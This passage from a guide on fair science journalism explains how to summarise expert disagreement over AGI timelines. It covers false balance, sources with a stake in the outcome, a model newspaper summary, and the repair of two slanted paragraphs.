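The last figure depends on where the poll divided the years, and opinions have changed since 2024. But the AGI dispute clearly looks more like the minimum wage dispute than the climate dispute, so quoting an expert from each side should distort it less than it would distort the climate dispute.

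Quoting only moderate experts can mislead in the opposite direction, by making experts seem to agree more than they do. In an experiment with film reviews, Koehler found that people rated the critics' agreement at 3.6 on average if they saw only the totals, 2.5 if they read the film's best and worst reviews, and 4.5 if they read two typical reviews. A summary that quoted only forecasters with medians in the 2030s might have the same effect as the typical reviews.

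The usual remedy for false balance is to tell readers where most experts stand. In an article by Northwestern University (2022), the psychologist David Rapp points out that if 99 doctors said you needed surgery and one disagreed, you would probably listen to the 99. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* found that telling readers the scientific consensus led them to give climate deniers less weight.

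The remedy is harder to apply to AI timelines because there is no group like the 99 doctors. The 2026 median forecasts from AI safety leaders and the LEAP experts were 17 years apart, though each group used its own version of AGI. It also isn't obvious whose expertise counts most, since AI researchers know how models work but may know little about forecasting or how companies adopt technology. Experts have also been badly wrong recently, most clearly about the Millennium Prize problems.

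A writer can still report the weight of evidence for each claim, even though experts disagree about the conclusion:

| Claim | Evidence | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do much longer software tasks than in 2024 | Strong | As a fact |
| AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress | One main study, with important evidence removed | As METR's estimate, with its range |
| Skill on checkable tasks carries over to other work | Mixed | As an open question, with evidence from both sides |
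| AI will do nearly all intellectual work by the end of 2031 | Experts disagree | As a forecast, with its author and date |

A writer would create false balance by quoting someone who denies the first claim as though the evidence were evenly divided, and would treat an open question as settled by stating the last claim as fact.

### Sources with something to gain

The heads of AI companies have inside knowledge, but their commercial interest in early dates makes their predictions less informative. Suppose a company head would predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if it were coming by then, and 80% of the time if it weren't. A reader who thought AGI within five years was 30% likely should raise that estimate to only about 33% after hearing the prediction. If an independent researcher would make the same prediction 60% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it wasn't,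 hearing it should raise the reader's estimate from 30% to about 56%.

People on both sides have a stake in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor write a newsletter named after their thesis that AI is a normal technology, and would lose some credibility if that thesis proved wrong. The AI Futures Project became well known for a scenario with "2027" in its title. AI safety groups may find it easier to raise money when people think the danger is close.

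Someone's interest in a conclusion is a reason to discount their word, but it doesn't refute an argument or a measurement that others can check. A writer should judge the argument and disclose the interest, in a clause such as "Dario Amodei, whose company sells AI, expects…". When a company supplies data, the writer should also say whether it controlled what outsiders could publish. A company's claims deserve more trust when they weaken its sales pitch, as when Anthropic said its figures for lines of code almost certainly overstated its productivity gains.

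### A model summary

This summary for a newspaper reader follows the five steps, using evidence available on 5 December 2026:

> Experts disagree about when AI will be able to do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. Some think this will more likely than not happen by the end of 2031, while others think it is probably at least ten years away. Those who expect it soon point to AI's rapid progress at programming. Tests by the research group METR suggest that the best AI now succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a working week, up from about five hours in January. AI is also helping to build better AI. METR estimated in November that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Critics say extra computing power may explain much of the gain, and Anthropic removed key evidence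 from the published study. Those who expect a longer wait say these results come mainly from tasks that a computer can check, whereas much office work has vaguer goals and relies on experience, and AI still learns poorly on the job. In October, OpenAI's AI agents, working alone, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, though that was twice their success rate in March. AI companies could also run out of spare chips between 2028 and 2032, which would slow progress, but those who expect such AI soon think it could arrive first. In spring 2026, an expert panel's answers implied about a 40% chance of reaching a stricter version of this milestone by 2050. In November the AI Futures Project, a group known for early dates, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Many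 experts have recently underestimated AI, but predictions that machines would soon match people have failed for sixty years. Even if such AI arrives soon, companies may take years to reorganise around it. Over the next year, an early date will look more likely if progress keeps accelerating and AI learns to manage long, loosely defined projects, and less likely if progress slows or AI remains unreliable at such work.

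The summary describes the milestone instead of calling it AGI. It also says that the LEAP panel used a stricter version. Without that detail, the gap between the two forecasts would seem to come entirely from disagreement about the pace of progress.

The three paragraphs of argument give each side about 100 words, counting replies. Comparing lengths is a useful check, but equal length doesn't make a summary fair, because a strong argument can be short. The paragraph on programming ends with an objection to short timelines, while the next two end with replies supporting them. Order may matter a little. Koehler found that people were more willing to base policy on the economists' views when the supporting comment came first (an average score of 3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.87), although the order didn't change how much agreement they perceived.

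Some of the omissions are debatable. The summary leaves out the Riemann hypothesis because it is vivid enough to dominate a short article and is less informative about work that nobody can check automatically. Someone with short timelines could fairly object that it was among the year's most surprising achievements. The summary also quotes no company head, since data from inside OpenAI and Anthropic are more informative than their leaders' predictions. Slow adoption gets only one sentence because it affects a later milestone, though an article about jobs should give it much more space.

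### Two slanted paragraphs, repaired

A paragraph can mislead even when it draws on real evidence. This one favours short timelines:

> AI can now work on its own for a week, and its abilities are doubling every few months. By 2028 it will be doing a year's work at a time. The heads of the top AI companies, who have seen models the public hasn't, agree that human-level AI is only a few years away. A few sceptics still insist that machines can't really think, but AI has just proved the Riemann hypothesis.

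The first sentence mistakes the length of the task for the time AI spends on it, leaves out the success rate and treats software as if it were all work. The second turns an extrapolation into a fact. The paragraph mentions what company heads know but not what they sell, and it replaces the sceptics' best argument with a weak one. The word "insist" also makes them sound stubborn. A repaired version keeps the same evidence:

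> On METR's tests, the best AI succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a working week. The length of these tasks has recently doubled every three or four months, and would reach a working year in 2028 if the trend continued. Sceptics doubt that this skill carries over to work that is hard to check. AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis shows that it can contribute to original research, though a computer can check a proof. The heads of leading AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years. They have seen unreleased models, but they also raise money on the promise of what AI will do.

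The next paragraph favours long timelines:

> Tech bosses have been promising human-level AI for years, and it never comes. A careful trial found that AI slows programmers down by 19%, and it has barely affected the economy. Experts don't expect human-level AI until 2050. The only people who say otherwise are selling AI or raising money to stop it.

The paragraph leaves out the trial's date and setting, and it counts the quiet economy against short timelines although both sides expected one. "Experts" means only the LEAP panel. The last sentence attacks people's motives and ignores their arguments. It can be repaired like this:

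Predictions that machines would soon match people have failed since the 1960s, and AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic growth. People who expect human-level AI soon reply that they didn't expect such an effect yet, and that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters predicted. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI. AI has improved since then, but a follow-up trial gave no reliable result. In spring 2026, one expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. A February survey of AI safety leaders gave 2033 for a somewhat different milestone, though people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work in that field.

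Both repaired paragraphs are much longer than the originals because they add qualifications and replies. A writer with room for only 70 words should cut whole arguments from both sides before cutting the words that make the remaining arguments accurate.
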